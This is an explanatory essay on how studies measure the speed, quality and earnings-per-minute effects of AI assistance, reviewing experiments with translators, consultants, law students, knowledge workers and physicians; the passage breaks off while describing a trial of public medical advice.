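# Speed and quality as separate results of AI assistance, and why measured value can rise while grades stay flat

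## What speed, quality and earnings per minute each measure

Researchers who study people working with AI usually record how long a task took and how good the finished work was. Many also report a figure that combines the two, such as earnings per minute, which can rise while quality stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes an experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants with newer language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) earned more per minute, but grades were about the same whichever model people used.

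An example below works through the simple arithmetic behind this. Whether the extra money per minute represents extra value is a harder question, and it depends on what speed, quality and earnings per minute each measure.

### Speed

Time on task is the number of minutes a person spends on one piece of work. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, whatever its quality. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each report has a throughput of three reports an hour.

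Time on task used to be easy to record, but AI has made it harder. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which software developers logged their time on tasks with AI allowed and with AI forbidden. Some developers who used agents (AI programs that carry out many steps on their own) had trouble giving a figure because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Some developers also said that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. In that case, even perfectly accurate times are for two different products.

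Productivity gains are also hard to measure because people change which tasks they do once AI speeds some of them up. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes a day.

- The old list of tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
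- The new list would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies somewhere between (assuming the engineer picks tasks sensibly), and depends on how well extra code changes make up for documents that nobody wrote. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it comes to 41%.

The three figures differ more when the speed-up is larger. In METR's version of the example, where code changes become five times faster, the speed-up is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and value rises by 124%.

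Workers also report larger gains in speed than in value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. An earlier METR study found that people overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points, so both figures may be too high. In an analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) adds that people use AI mostly on tasks where they expect it to help, so even a tenfold time saving on those tasks doesn't speed up the rest of their work.

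Merali's participants all worked on set tasks, so they couldn't reshuffle their work in this way. That makes the timings easier to compare, but it also means they can't show what people would have done with the minutes they saved.

### How a pay scheme merges speed and quality

Output quality is how good the finished work is, regardless of how long it took. A grade is the score a grader gives that work, in Merali's case on a seven-point scale. The Merali trial registration of May 2025 lists time taken, earnings per hour and grade as three separate primary outcomes.

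The merging happens through pay. Merali paid $15 for any task with a grade of at least 2, and another $15 if the grade was 5 or above. That second cut-off is the bonus threshold. Two ratios follow:

- Earnings per minute is the base pay for an accepted task divided by the minutes spent on it.
- Total earnings per minute is base pay plus any bonus, divided by the same minutes.

Since the base pay is always $15, the first ratio is just speed expressed in dollars. Once a task is accepted, its grade has no effect on that ratio. The second ratio reflects quality only through whether the grade reached 5.

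Suppose a task takes 25 minutes and pays $15, plus a $15 bonus that 30% of submissions earn. Average pay is $19.50 per task, or $0.78 a minute. If a better model cuts the time to 20 minutes without changing any grades, average pay per task stays the same, but earnings per minute rise 25% to $0.975. Someone who saw only earnings per minute might conclude that the work had improved.

Quality can also improve without raising pay. If a submission's average grade from two graders rises from 2.5 to 4.5, the gain is more than three times the average effect of AI on grades in Merali's experiment, but pay stays the same. A rise from 4.5 to 5 doubles the pay, and a further rise from 5 to 7 adds nothing. For quality alone to produce the example's 25% rise in earnings per minute, with the time fixed at 25 minutes, the share of submissions graded 5 or above would have to increase from 30% to 62.5%.

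### How researchers score quality

All of this takes the grade itself for granted, and a grade is a much shakier thing than a number of minutes.

Asking experts, as Merali did, is the obvious way to measure quality, but experts are slow and they disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabelled work by people and AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Hiding the source was only partly effective because the models had recognisable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law answers, three human graders agreed fully in only 3 of 20 cases. Such noise mostly averages out over hundreds of submissions, but it makes small changes hard to detect, so flat grades don't rule out a small improvement.

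A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, makes graders more consistent by narrowing what they look at. The travel-plan rubric in *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) reserves its top mark for plans with flight numbers and a named restaurant for every meal, but it doesn't assess whether the restaurants are good. Rubrics also give partial credit, which can make unusable work look better than it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, the best two scored 65% on average. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two newer ones at the top of Epoch's capability index, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

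Many researchers now grade work with an AI judge, a language model that scores it against written criteria. This is cheap and fast, and the results are sometimes close to expert grading. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists the known faults. The order of the answers can change a judge's scores, judges favour text they generated, and a judge's scores can be very repeatable but match human scores poorly. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI graders marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of scale also changes how well human and AI graders agree, with the best match on a scale from 0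 to 5.

Those faults are worst for the comparison at issue here. *BenGER* (2026) used a statistical test to check whether an AI judge could stand in for a legal expert. The judge scored 0.60 on answers written by people, above the pass mark of 0.5, but zero on answers written by language models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that its developers had tuned to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it accepted 2.3 to 2.9 times as much work as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models correctly, but a researcher who relied on it would have measured a steep rise in quality that was partly the judge's error.

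Automated tests give software a clear pass or fail, but they are an imperfect measure of its quality. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into open-source projects, to review 296 code changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests were not good enough to accept. That figure is adjusted for how strict the reviewers were, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that had already gone into those projects. OpenAI notes in a review of coding benchmarks that some tests are also too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and other good solutions fail them.

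Ideally, a study would also track what happens to the work afterwards, such as whether the client pays, whether the code stays in use, or whether a colleague has to redo it. The Center for AI Safety gets fairly close by having evaluators judge real freelance projects by whether a paying client would accept the result, though the evaluators still have to imagine the client's decision. Later use takes weeks or years to observe, and it depends on many things besides quality, since even a sound report can go unread. Merali's tasks simulated professional work, so the memos had no later use to observe.

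### Quality against interaction cost

Earnings per minute combines quality and effort in a single number. Imai, İnan and Alikhani propose another such measure, which drops the pay threshold and replaces minutes with the amount of text exchanged between the person and the AI.

Their formula needs the idea of a standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual results typically lie from their average. In Merali's experiment AI raised the average grade by 0.6 points, or 0.34 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 1.75 points. A z-score is a result counted in standard deviations above or below the average. For each session of work, Imai and colleagues compute

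P = z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is the quality of the finished work, C is the cost of the interaction, and both z-scores compare the session with others on the same task. A session with quality one standard deviation above average and cost half a standard deviation below it gets 1.5. The cost is

C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The AI's tokens count half as much because reading is faster than writing.

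The cost term measures differences that a grade misses. Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality group, one used 854 tokens and another used 60,324, about 70 times as many. These were the lowest and highest totals in the group. User ratings don't reliably reveal such differences either. Of six kinds of rating, only one fell clearly as the cost term rose at equal quality. In a data visualisation task, people were more confident in their results after sessions with a higher cost term, again at equal quality.

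This measure would count an improvement from 2.5 to 4.5 in full, which is a clear advantage over a bonus threshold. But the score is purely relative. If every session on a task used half as much text, every z-score would stay the same and so would P. The measure therefore suits comparisons between sessions on the same task, but it is much less useful for tracking progress over several years of models unless the researcher pools all the years before standardising. Giving quality and effort equal weight is also a choice, though the main findings held up under other weights. And because the measure uses text to estimate effort, it greatly understates the effort a user spends on a short answer that takes an hour to check.

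### With or without AI, newer or older

Whether AI helps compared with no AI is a separate question from whether a newer model helps more than an older one. People often confuse the two, but the answers can differ.

Answering the second question requires a measure of how advanced a model is, such as its release date or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Researchers usually compare training compute in tenfold steps. Among the models in Merali's sample, compute grew about sixfold a year, so a tenfold step took about 15 months. A regression slope gives the average change in an outcome for each step. Among people who had AI, Merali's slope for time on task is about 6% less time per tenfold increase in compute.

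A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval is built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Merali's standard error implies such an interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more, so the compute data alone can't rule out that bigger models save no extra time.

In Merali's study, AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 with all the models pooled, but there was no sign that models trained with more compute raised grades further. Among AI users on tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the slope of grades against training compute was −0.03 points per tenfold increase, which is effectively flat.

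Merali's regressions on release date mix the effect of having any AI with the effect of having a better model. They include the people who had no AI, and place them at month zero, November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. On the same kind of tasks, grades then appear to rise by 0.032 points a month, or nearly 0.4 a year. Part of the contrast may come from using dates instead of compute, but a jump from no AI to any AI will tilt the line upwards even if all the models are equally good. Merali's estimate that task time falls by 8% per year of model progress comes from the same set-up, so it also mixes the two effects.

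Comparing AI use with no AI is also getting harder. In METR's developer experiment, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking". The withheld tasks are probably the ones where AI saves the most time, so the estimate of time saved comes out too low. In a comparison of newer and older models, nobody has to give up AI, although some participants have to use a model they would no longer choose.

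## The view that AI raises speed and quality together

In the most optimistic of the four views, people work faster and produce better work with AI than without it, and a newer model improves both speed and quality further.

A language model gives the worker a draft within seconds. On this view, a good draft both saves time, because the worker has less to write and fix, and improves the finished piece, because the work starts from a higher standard. Better models write better drafts, so speed and quality should keep rising together. If that's right, earnings per minute understates progress, because base pay for an accepted task doesn't rise with its grade.

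The view also implies that, as training compute goes up, task times should fall and grades should rise in the same experiment. Most of the early studies couldn't test this, because they gave everyone the same model.

### Writing and consulting in 2023

For *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random group use ChatGPT.

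- **Speed:** ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%. At that pace a writer finishes about 67% more pieces an hour.
- **Quality:** ChatGPT raised it by 18%.

The weaker writers gained the most. Many participants also seem to have found the tool useful. Two weeks later, those who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs, and two months later they were still 1.6 times as likely.

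*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. It used GPT-4, the most capable model available in June 2023. All 758 consultants first did a task without AI. About a third then continued without it, a third got GPT-4, and a third got GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write prompts.

Half of the consultants developed a new product in 18 subtasks that ranged from creative ideas to analysis and persuasive writing. The other half had to find the right answer to a business case using figures and interviews. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 could not do it well.

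| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: minutes spent | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence rating | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The optimistic view looks right for the product tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 took about 25% less time, and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard puts the gain in quality at about 32%. In its own 2023 account, BCG reports that around 90% of participants improved, and that people did best when they didn't try to improve the model's draft. That fits the idea that most of the gain comes from the draft itself.

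On the business case, consultants with GPT-4 still finished sooner, but across the two AI groups the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. Consultants who also had the overview were even faster than those with GPT-4 alone and were right less often, although chance could explain that difference in accuracy.

Their answers were also rated more coherent, by 18% with GPT-4 alone and by 25% with the overview added, so a study that scored only coherence would have found gains in both speed and quality. Measuring correct answers per hour would also have hidden the drop in accuracy. If the consultants had done such cases back to back, all three groups would have produced 1.3 to 1.4 correct answers an hour, because the AI users' extra speed made up for their extra mistakes. But the group without AI would have given about one wrong answer every four hours, and the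 group with the overview nearly one an hour. Whether those results are equally good depends on how much a wrong recommendation harms the client.

A defender of the optimistic view can fairly reply that the researchers chose this task to expose a weakness in GPT-4, and that later models may succeed at any particular task GPT-4 failed. But the consultants were doing familiar work and had no clear sign that the model would mislead them on this task. As long as some such tasks remain, a worker who trusts every draft equally will sometimes produce worse work in less time.

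A later experiment at Procter & Gamble is consistent with the favourable half of these results. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), 791 professionals worked on real product innovation problems, alone or in pairs and with or without AI. Those who worked alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

### Thirteen models and 300 translators

None of this shows whether a better model raises quality further. Merali tested that directly in a 2024 translation experiment, before the one with consultants, data analysts and managers. The translation experiment is the best evidence for the optimistic view.

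Merali recruited 300 professional translators from the freelancing sites Freelancer and Fiverr, split evenly between Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year of experience, and over 70% had three years or more. Each person first translated a short English text without any software, to measure their skill, and then translated five more, for 1,800 tasks. The texts included economics abstracts, a politician's question about a bad harvest and a passage of literary prose, and each took about ten minutes without AI. Translators worked with one of thirteen models or with none, and those with a model practised using it before the tasks that counted.

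Three experienced translators graded every submission on a seven-point scale, and Merali used the average. The graders could double their pay by staying close to the other graders' marks. This encouraged care but may also have discouraged unusual grades for unusual translations. The translators being graded received $10 for all six tasks, plus $2 for each task with an average grade of at least 6.

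With all thirteen models pooled, AI cut the average time by 31%, from 10 minutes to 6.9. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference too small to rule out chance (p = 0.148). Only 108 of the tasks were done without AI, so the no-AI average is imprecise. After Merali adjusted for language and text, the difference in grades was 0.24 points and statistically significant.

The comparison between models gave a much clearer result for quality. Each tenfold increase in training compute

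- cut the time per task by 12.3%,
- raised grades by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, and
- raised total earnings per minute by 16.1%.

The standard error on the grade result implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.31 points, so the result is very unlikely to be noise. Before the trial began, Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, registered productivity by training compute as the main outcome and did not list grades separately. Because the grade result is not borderline, this omission is not a reason for caution.

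These slopes also help explain why the pooled gain in quality was so small. Merali's fitted line for grades reaches the no-AI average of 4.51 at roughly 10²⁴ operations of training compute, about the amount Merali gives for the ChatGPT model in Noy and Zhang's experiment. On that line, the smaller models saved translators time without improving their translations, and only the larger ones did both. The crossing point is very uncertain because the no-AI average is, but the draft explanation predicts this pattern, since even a poor draft can save typing.

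The 16.1% rise in earnings per minute is weaker evidence of better quality than it seems, because most of it came from speed. If pay per task had stayed the same, the 12.3% cut in time would still have raised pay per minute by 14%. Grades clearly improved, but the bonus threshold of 6 was well above the average grade, so many real improvements earned nothing.

The average behind that percentage, $1.18 a minute, is also oddly high. A translator could earn at most about $3.67 for one task, counting a sixth of the flat fee and the bonus, which is 53 cents a minute over the 6.9 minutes of an average AI-assisted task. Some people probably submitted work very quickly. Averaging each task's own rate gives those submissions a lot of weight, since a task finished in one minute has seven times the rate of an equally paid task that takes seven. The separate results for time and grades are a safer basis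 for the optimistic view than the earnings figure.

Merali also split the translators by how long they had taken on the first text, counting those who took less than the median time as higher-skilled. Merali reports that each tenfold increase in compute saved the higher-skilled group 4.9% of their time and the lower-skilled group 21.1%.

That ratio overstates the difference. Both percentages appear to be the time saved divided by the average for everyone, about 427 seconds. But on Merali's fitted lines, the faster translators spent about four minutes on a task with AI and the slower ones about ten. Relative to each group's own average, the savings are roughly 10% for the faster translators and 15% for the slower ones. The gap in seconds is still large, at about 21 against 90. The split covers only speed, so it doesn't show that better models raised the grades of weaker translators more.

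Merali projects from these results that AI will raise US productivity by at least 6.9% over a decade. It assumes that gains on other kinds of work grow with compute in the same proportion as they did in translation. That assumption looks doubtful after Merali's later experiment, where a tenfold increase in compute cut task time by only about 6% and didn't raise grades on analysis and writing.

The translation tasks were short and tested a single skill. The thirteen models spanned slightly more than a hundredfold range of compute, or about two and a half years of progress at the pace in Merali's later sample. The largest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old. Within that range, speed and quality did rise together as models improved.

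### Legal work with older and newer tools

Law provides a second comparison between generations, though a looser one. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, co-wrote two randomised trials with different tools.

In the earlier trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks to do with or without GPT-4. They timed the students and graded their work without knowing who had used AI.

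- **Speed:** GPT-4 brought large and consistent gains, and it saved slow and fast students about the same amount of time.
- **Quality:** The gains were slight and varied from task to task. Where GPT-4 did help, the least skilled students improved the most.

Results like these led some people to conclude that AI mainly makes work faster. *Cognition is All You Need* (2024), which argues for a different kind of AI system, accepted that language models speed up work but called their contribution to quality "questionable". It noted that in several studies people believed their work had improved, but graders found no meaningful change.

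In the later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students six tasks. Some students used o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Others used Vincent AI, a legal research tool that finds sources and supplies them to a language model. The rest had no AI.

- **Speed:** Both tools kept the kind of time savings that the earlier trial had found.
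- **Quality:** Both tools raised it significantly, which GPT-4 had not done consistently.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports a combined gain of roughly 34% to 140% in quality points per minute (the score divided by the time), depending on the tool and the task. Like earnings per minute, this measure can rise a lot without any change in quality. A student who gets the same score in 25% less time gains about 34%, and one who gets the same score in 58% less time gains about 140%. In the translation experiment, AI raised grade points per minute by 52%, and the time saving alone would have raised them by 45%. The 2025 trial is therefore useful to the optimistic view because of its separate quality scores.

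The pair of trials is weaker evidence than the translation experiment. Nobody randomly assigned students to GPT-4 or o1-preview, and the tasks and students also differed between the trials. Vincent AI can consult legal sources, so it differs from GPT-4 in more than its generation. Still, the results changed in the direction the view predicts, on work that is longer and more analytical than translating a paragraph.

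The two newer tools differed in how many hallucinations, which are invented facts or cases that look real, ended up in students' work. Students with o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but some of their work contained hallucinations. Students with Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

### Who gains the most

In several of these experiments the weakest workers improved the most, as we would expect if the gains come from the model supplying a decent draft. Someone who would have written a poor draft ends up with much better work, while an expert mostly saves time.

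*Verified, not generated* (2026) finds the same thing in other kinds of work. In one study, a customer-support assistant trained on successful agents' conversations raised productivity most among novices. In another, inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. The paper attributes these results to the AI either supplying expertise that weaker users lacked or working on tasks where its output was reliably good.

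AI can also help people with work they have never been taught to do. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, gave a random group of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. On tasks beyond their formal training, AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on tasks apprentices did badly without AI, and those who used it understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards. Apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more, so those who start furthest behind on a task don't always benefit most.

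The way a company divides the work can even reverse the pattern. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing firm where a chatbot took over the routine first stage of sales and filtered out uninterested customers. Less skilled agents became slower because the customers who reached them were harder to deal with, while more skilled agents reported more freedom and motivation. The AI had taken over the easy part of the job, so weaker agents had no draft to work from.

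Large gains among weaker workers raise average quality, even if the best work gets no better. This may have happened in BCG's product tasks, where BCG describes consultants with GPT-4 as having "converged" on a higher level of performance. If a model mostly brings people up to the standard of its own draft, grades will rise again only when the next model writes a better draft.

Individual grades can't capture the downside of people's work becoming more alike. Bottesch (2025), in *Towards Generative Monoculture?*, studied 99 knowledge workers at an industrial company and found that AI made their output more similar in style and content. A grader who reads each piece separately may give high grades to ten good but nearly identical proposals. Bottesch also found early evidence that better prompting and more critical handling of the AI's output could reduce the effect.

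### Finding information and packaging it

The clearest limit on the optimistic view comes from a field experiment in which quality rose on some everyday tasks and fell on another. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) studied 128 knowledge workers from a multinational industrial company, who did three tasks either with or without AI. Klier calls the tasks knowledge acquisition, packaging and creation. A page from the University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* project, which appears to describe the same experiment, lists them as researching information, summarising content and developing new ideas, and names the company as Liebherr.

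| Task | Speed with AI | Quality with AI | Spread in quality between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Higher | Lower | Wider |
| Summarising it | Higher | Higher | Narrower |
| Developing ideas | Higher | Higher | Narrower |

Two of the three rows match the optimistic view's predictions, including the larger benefit for weaker workers. The row for finding information is a problem for that view, because the same people at the same company got faster and worse. The consultants' business case suggests how large such a loss can be. Correct answers fell by 13 percentage points with GPT-4 and by 24 with GPT-4 and the overview, although that task involved a good deal of analysis as well as looking things up.

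The most plausible reason that finding information differs from summarising it is how easily a worker can check the draft. Someone summarising a report has it open, so a wrong figure or a missing point is fairly easy to spot. The model also has the text to work from and doesn't need to rely on what it learned in training. When the task is to come up with new ideas, there usually isn't a single right answer, and the worker can reject a bad suggestion on sight.

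A worker who asks a model to find something has much less to judge the answer by. The answer may be out of date, incomplete or invented without any sign of this in the text. Checking it properly means repeating some of the search, which uses up the time the model saved. Coherent writing can also be misleading. In the consulting experiment, the groups that gave more wrong answers also received higher ratings for coherence.

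This would also explain the wider spread. Suppose some workers check the model's answer against other sources and others paste it in. Those who check get good results, while the others' results depend on whether the model is right, so the gap between them grows. In summarising, the model's draft is usually sound, so checking makes less difference.

*Verified, not generated* draws a similar explanation from other cases where AI did harm or widened gaps. In each case, users had to decide what to accept. In one study, the AI gave entrepreneurs in Kenya open-ended advice, and they had to work out which of it to follow. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and they learned less.

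Earlier studies of searching with AI gave mixed results. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, by Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, reports on 310 people who had to find information, answer multiple-choice questions about it and write marketing text. People with AI were faster, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and quality. The time saving therefore wasn't just a result of sloppier work, but this doesn't establish that the work was equally accurate. *Cognition is All You Need* cites another study from 2023 in which faster work on some tasks came with moderately lower correctness.

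AI need not always make research worse. The University of Ulm's project ran from 2024 to July 2025, so its participants had much weaker models than people have now. The legal trial with Vincent AI also suggests a remedy, because students whose tool looked up real sources made up no more information than students without AI. A tool that shows where each fact came from makes checking easier, so finding information becomes more like summarising it.

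Better search would help most if people kept checking as carefully as before. If they check less because the model is usually right, they could lose some of the gain in quality but keep the gain in speed.

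## The view that users hold back the quality of better models

In Merali's translation experiment, grades rose as the models improved. In the later experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, grades stayed flat, even though the models' own answers to the same tasks kept getting better. Merali concludes that the people using the models were the bottleneck.

On this view, the quality of the finished work depends on the model's draft and what the person does with it. A capable person can fix a poor draft, but if the draft is already better than anything they could write, their changes may well make it worse. Each new model would then write better drafts, but people would not hand in better work. They could still finish sooner, so earnings per minute would rise while grades stayed flat.

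To test this view, a study must grade AI-only output, which is the model's own answer with no human editing, as well as the work of people with and without AI.

### An experiment with 500 professionals

Merali recruited most participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They needed at least a year's experience in their profession and a salary above $40,000, and the screening survey ruled out about 90% of applicants. Nearly half of the final group had five or more years of experience.

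The trial registration shows that Merali planned to test sixteen models with 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. The actual experiment had twice as many people but only three professions and thirteen models, from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of these models or no AI. Those with a model practised first, then used it through a plain text chat with little access to other tools.

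Each profession had three tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average. Professionals with over five years' experience in the same field graded the results. A grade of 5 raised the pay from $15 to $30, so participants had a strong reason to care about quality as well as speed.

Five of the nine tasks were non-agentic. In one, a data analyst at an online grocery company gets the results of a test of four checkout pages. Of the old page's 1,000 visitors, 12.5% bought something. The three new pages had 250 to 3,000 visitors each, and between 13.9% and 14.2% of them bought something. The analyst has to calculate confidence intervals and write a memo of 250 to 300 words that recommends a design, if any. The instructions contain everything needed. Chance could explain each new page's lead over the old one, so an analyst who picks the page with the highest percentage gets the task wrong.

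The other four tasks were agentic. In one, a manager has a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. The draft looks AI-written, and several of its figures seem wrong. The manager must find the correct figures in two International Monetary Fund reports, rewrite the draft in 500 words, and send the analyst a feedback email. A chat model can rewrite the text in seconds, but someone still has to find the relevant pages and add them to the chat.

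### Gains over working without AI

With all thirteen models pooled, AI raised earnings per minute by 81%, grades by 0.6 points and total earnings per minute by 146%. The gains were much larger on non-agentic tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain on non-agentic tasks | Gain on agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute | $0.69 | $1.24 | $0.83 | $0.18 |
| Grade | 3.32 | 3.91 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
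| Total earnings per minute | $0.73 | $1.79 | $1.58 | $0.34 |

Merali attributes about 53% of the rise in total earnings per minute to speed and 47% to more submissions reaching the bonus threshold. But the average time per task fell by only about two minutes, which could be due to chance, so the earnings figures warrant caution.

None of the three gains on agentic tasks was statistically significant. The gap between agentic and non-agentic tasks was barely significant at the 5% level for the two earnings measures. It was not significant for grades (p = 0.11), so AI may have improved quality by similar amounts on both kinds of task. Merali also warns that a text-only chat probably understates what current models can do on agentic tasks.

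### Gains from newer models

Merali found that task time fell by about 8% for each year later that a model came out. The fall was 10.7% a year on non-agentic tasks and 4.8% on agentic tasks, though the latter was not statistically significant. With each year of model progress, earnings rose by about $14 an hour and total earnings by about $26. All of these figures partly reflect having any AI at all.

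Total earnings rose about twice as fast as base earnings, but Merali doesn't take this as a sign that newer models helped people earn more bonuses. The bonus doubles the pay for a task, so we would expect the same gap if people simply finished bonus-winning work sooner.

Merali also divides the yearly time saving between bigger models and better methods. Merali uses the time saved per tenfold increase in training compute to calculate that compute accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points, or roughly 56%, and attributes the other 44% to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs, data and training methods.

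That split is unreliable. The 8.3 points are the only figure from a sample that includes people without AI, so the remainder contains some of the benefit of having AI at all. In the other direction, bigger models tend to be newer, so some of the saving Merali credits to compute probably came from better methods.

### People, models and the two together

The main comparison behind this view covers only the non-agentic tasks, which a chat model can answer without outside help. Merali collected 109 AI-only answers from eleven models and had experts grade them by the same criteria as the participants' work.

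People without AI averaged a grade of 3.52 on these tasks. AI-only grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People with AI averaged about 4.35, and their grades showed no sign of rising as the models got bigger.

| | With the weaker models | With the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only grade | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Grade of people with AI | About 4.3 | About 4.3 |
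| Difference | 0.6 to 1.0 points higher with a person | 0.7 to 1.7 points lower with a person |

On Merali's fitted line, AI-only answers overtake those of people working alone at a little over 10²³ operations of training compute, and those of people working with AI at about 5 × 10²⁴. Between those two points, the model is already better than the average participant, but a person can still improve its answer. Beyond the second point, the model does better alone than with a person's help.

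Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only when it is slightly better than what they would have written, and that they edit a much better draft down towards their own level. Merali describes the value of better models as "being lost in the 'last mile'" between the model and the finished work.

The pay scheme makes this result stranger. A participant with one of the best models could usually have earned the full $30 in a few minutes by pasting in the instructions and submitting the reply unchanged. But the average grade of people with AI was below the bonus threshold, so they were apparently giving up money as well as quality.

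In a January 2026 post about the experiment, Merali says that the reasons are unknown and that the study wasn't designed to find them. The grades compare group averages and don't show how individual drafts changed. Participants rated their use of the AI at 3.59 out of 5 on average, so some may have written much of the text themselves. Someone who never asked for a full draft, or ignored the one they got, would lower the average without making any draft worse. It's therefore safer to say that people failed to use the strongest models' answers than that they damaged them.

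The rise in AI-only grades is clearly more than chance (p < 0.01), although each model's average comes from only about ten answers, so the highest of the eleven averages probably overstates that model's quality somewhat. The flat trend for people with AI is less precise, and a modest rise would also fit the data. The registration doesn't mention AI-only answers, so this comparison may have been added later.

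The translation experiment also shows that users don't limit quality on every kind of work. One possible reason is that a translator can check each sentence of a draft against the original, while a consultant judging a strategy memo has nothing similar to compare it with.

### The same comparison in medicine

Medical researchers have compared people, AI and the two together more often than most researchers, using cases with correct answers or detailed marking schemes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the 2024 study that drew attention to the problem. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

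In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to close that gap by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They gave 70 physicians cases of the same kind and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The physicians pasted in the whole case, so the model didn't depend on their summary. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other wrote their own answers first, and the model then compared these with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised both.

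| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but the AI was not significantly better than physicians with AI by either figure. The gap between them had shrunk from 16 percentage points in the earlier trial to between 2 and 8. After the physicians who answered first saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. So these doctors were fairly good at taking useful advice, though they still didn't do better than the model.

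Everett and colleagues also saw signs that physicians influenced the model. They had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on those answers anyway. A user can therefore lower the quality of a model's draft before editing it.

A different trial tested decisions about treatment and care rather than diagnosis. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians on five such cases by 6.5 percentage points. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the trial's own report, adds that physicians using GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. So the physicians did use the model's knowledge here, though they spent almost two minutes longer on each case.

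The largest loss came when members of the public used AI for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

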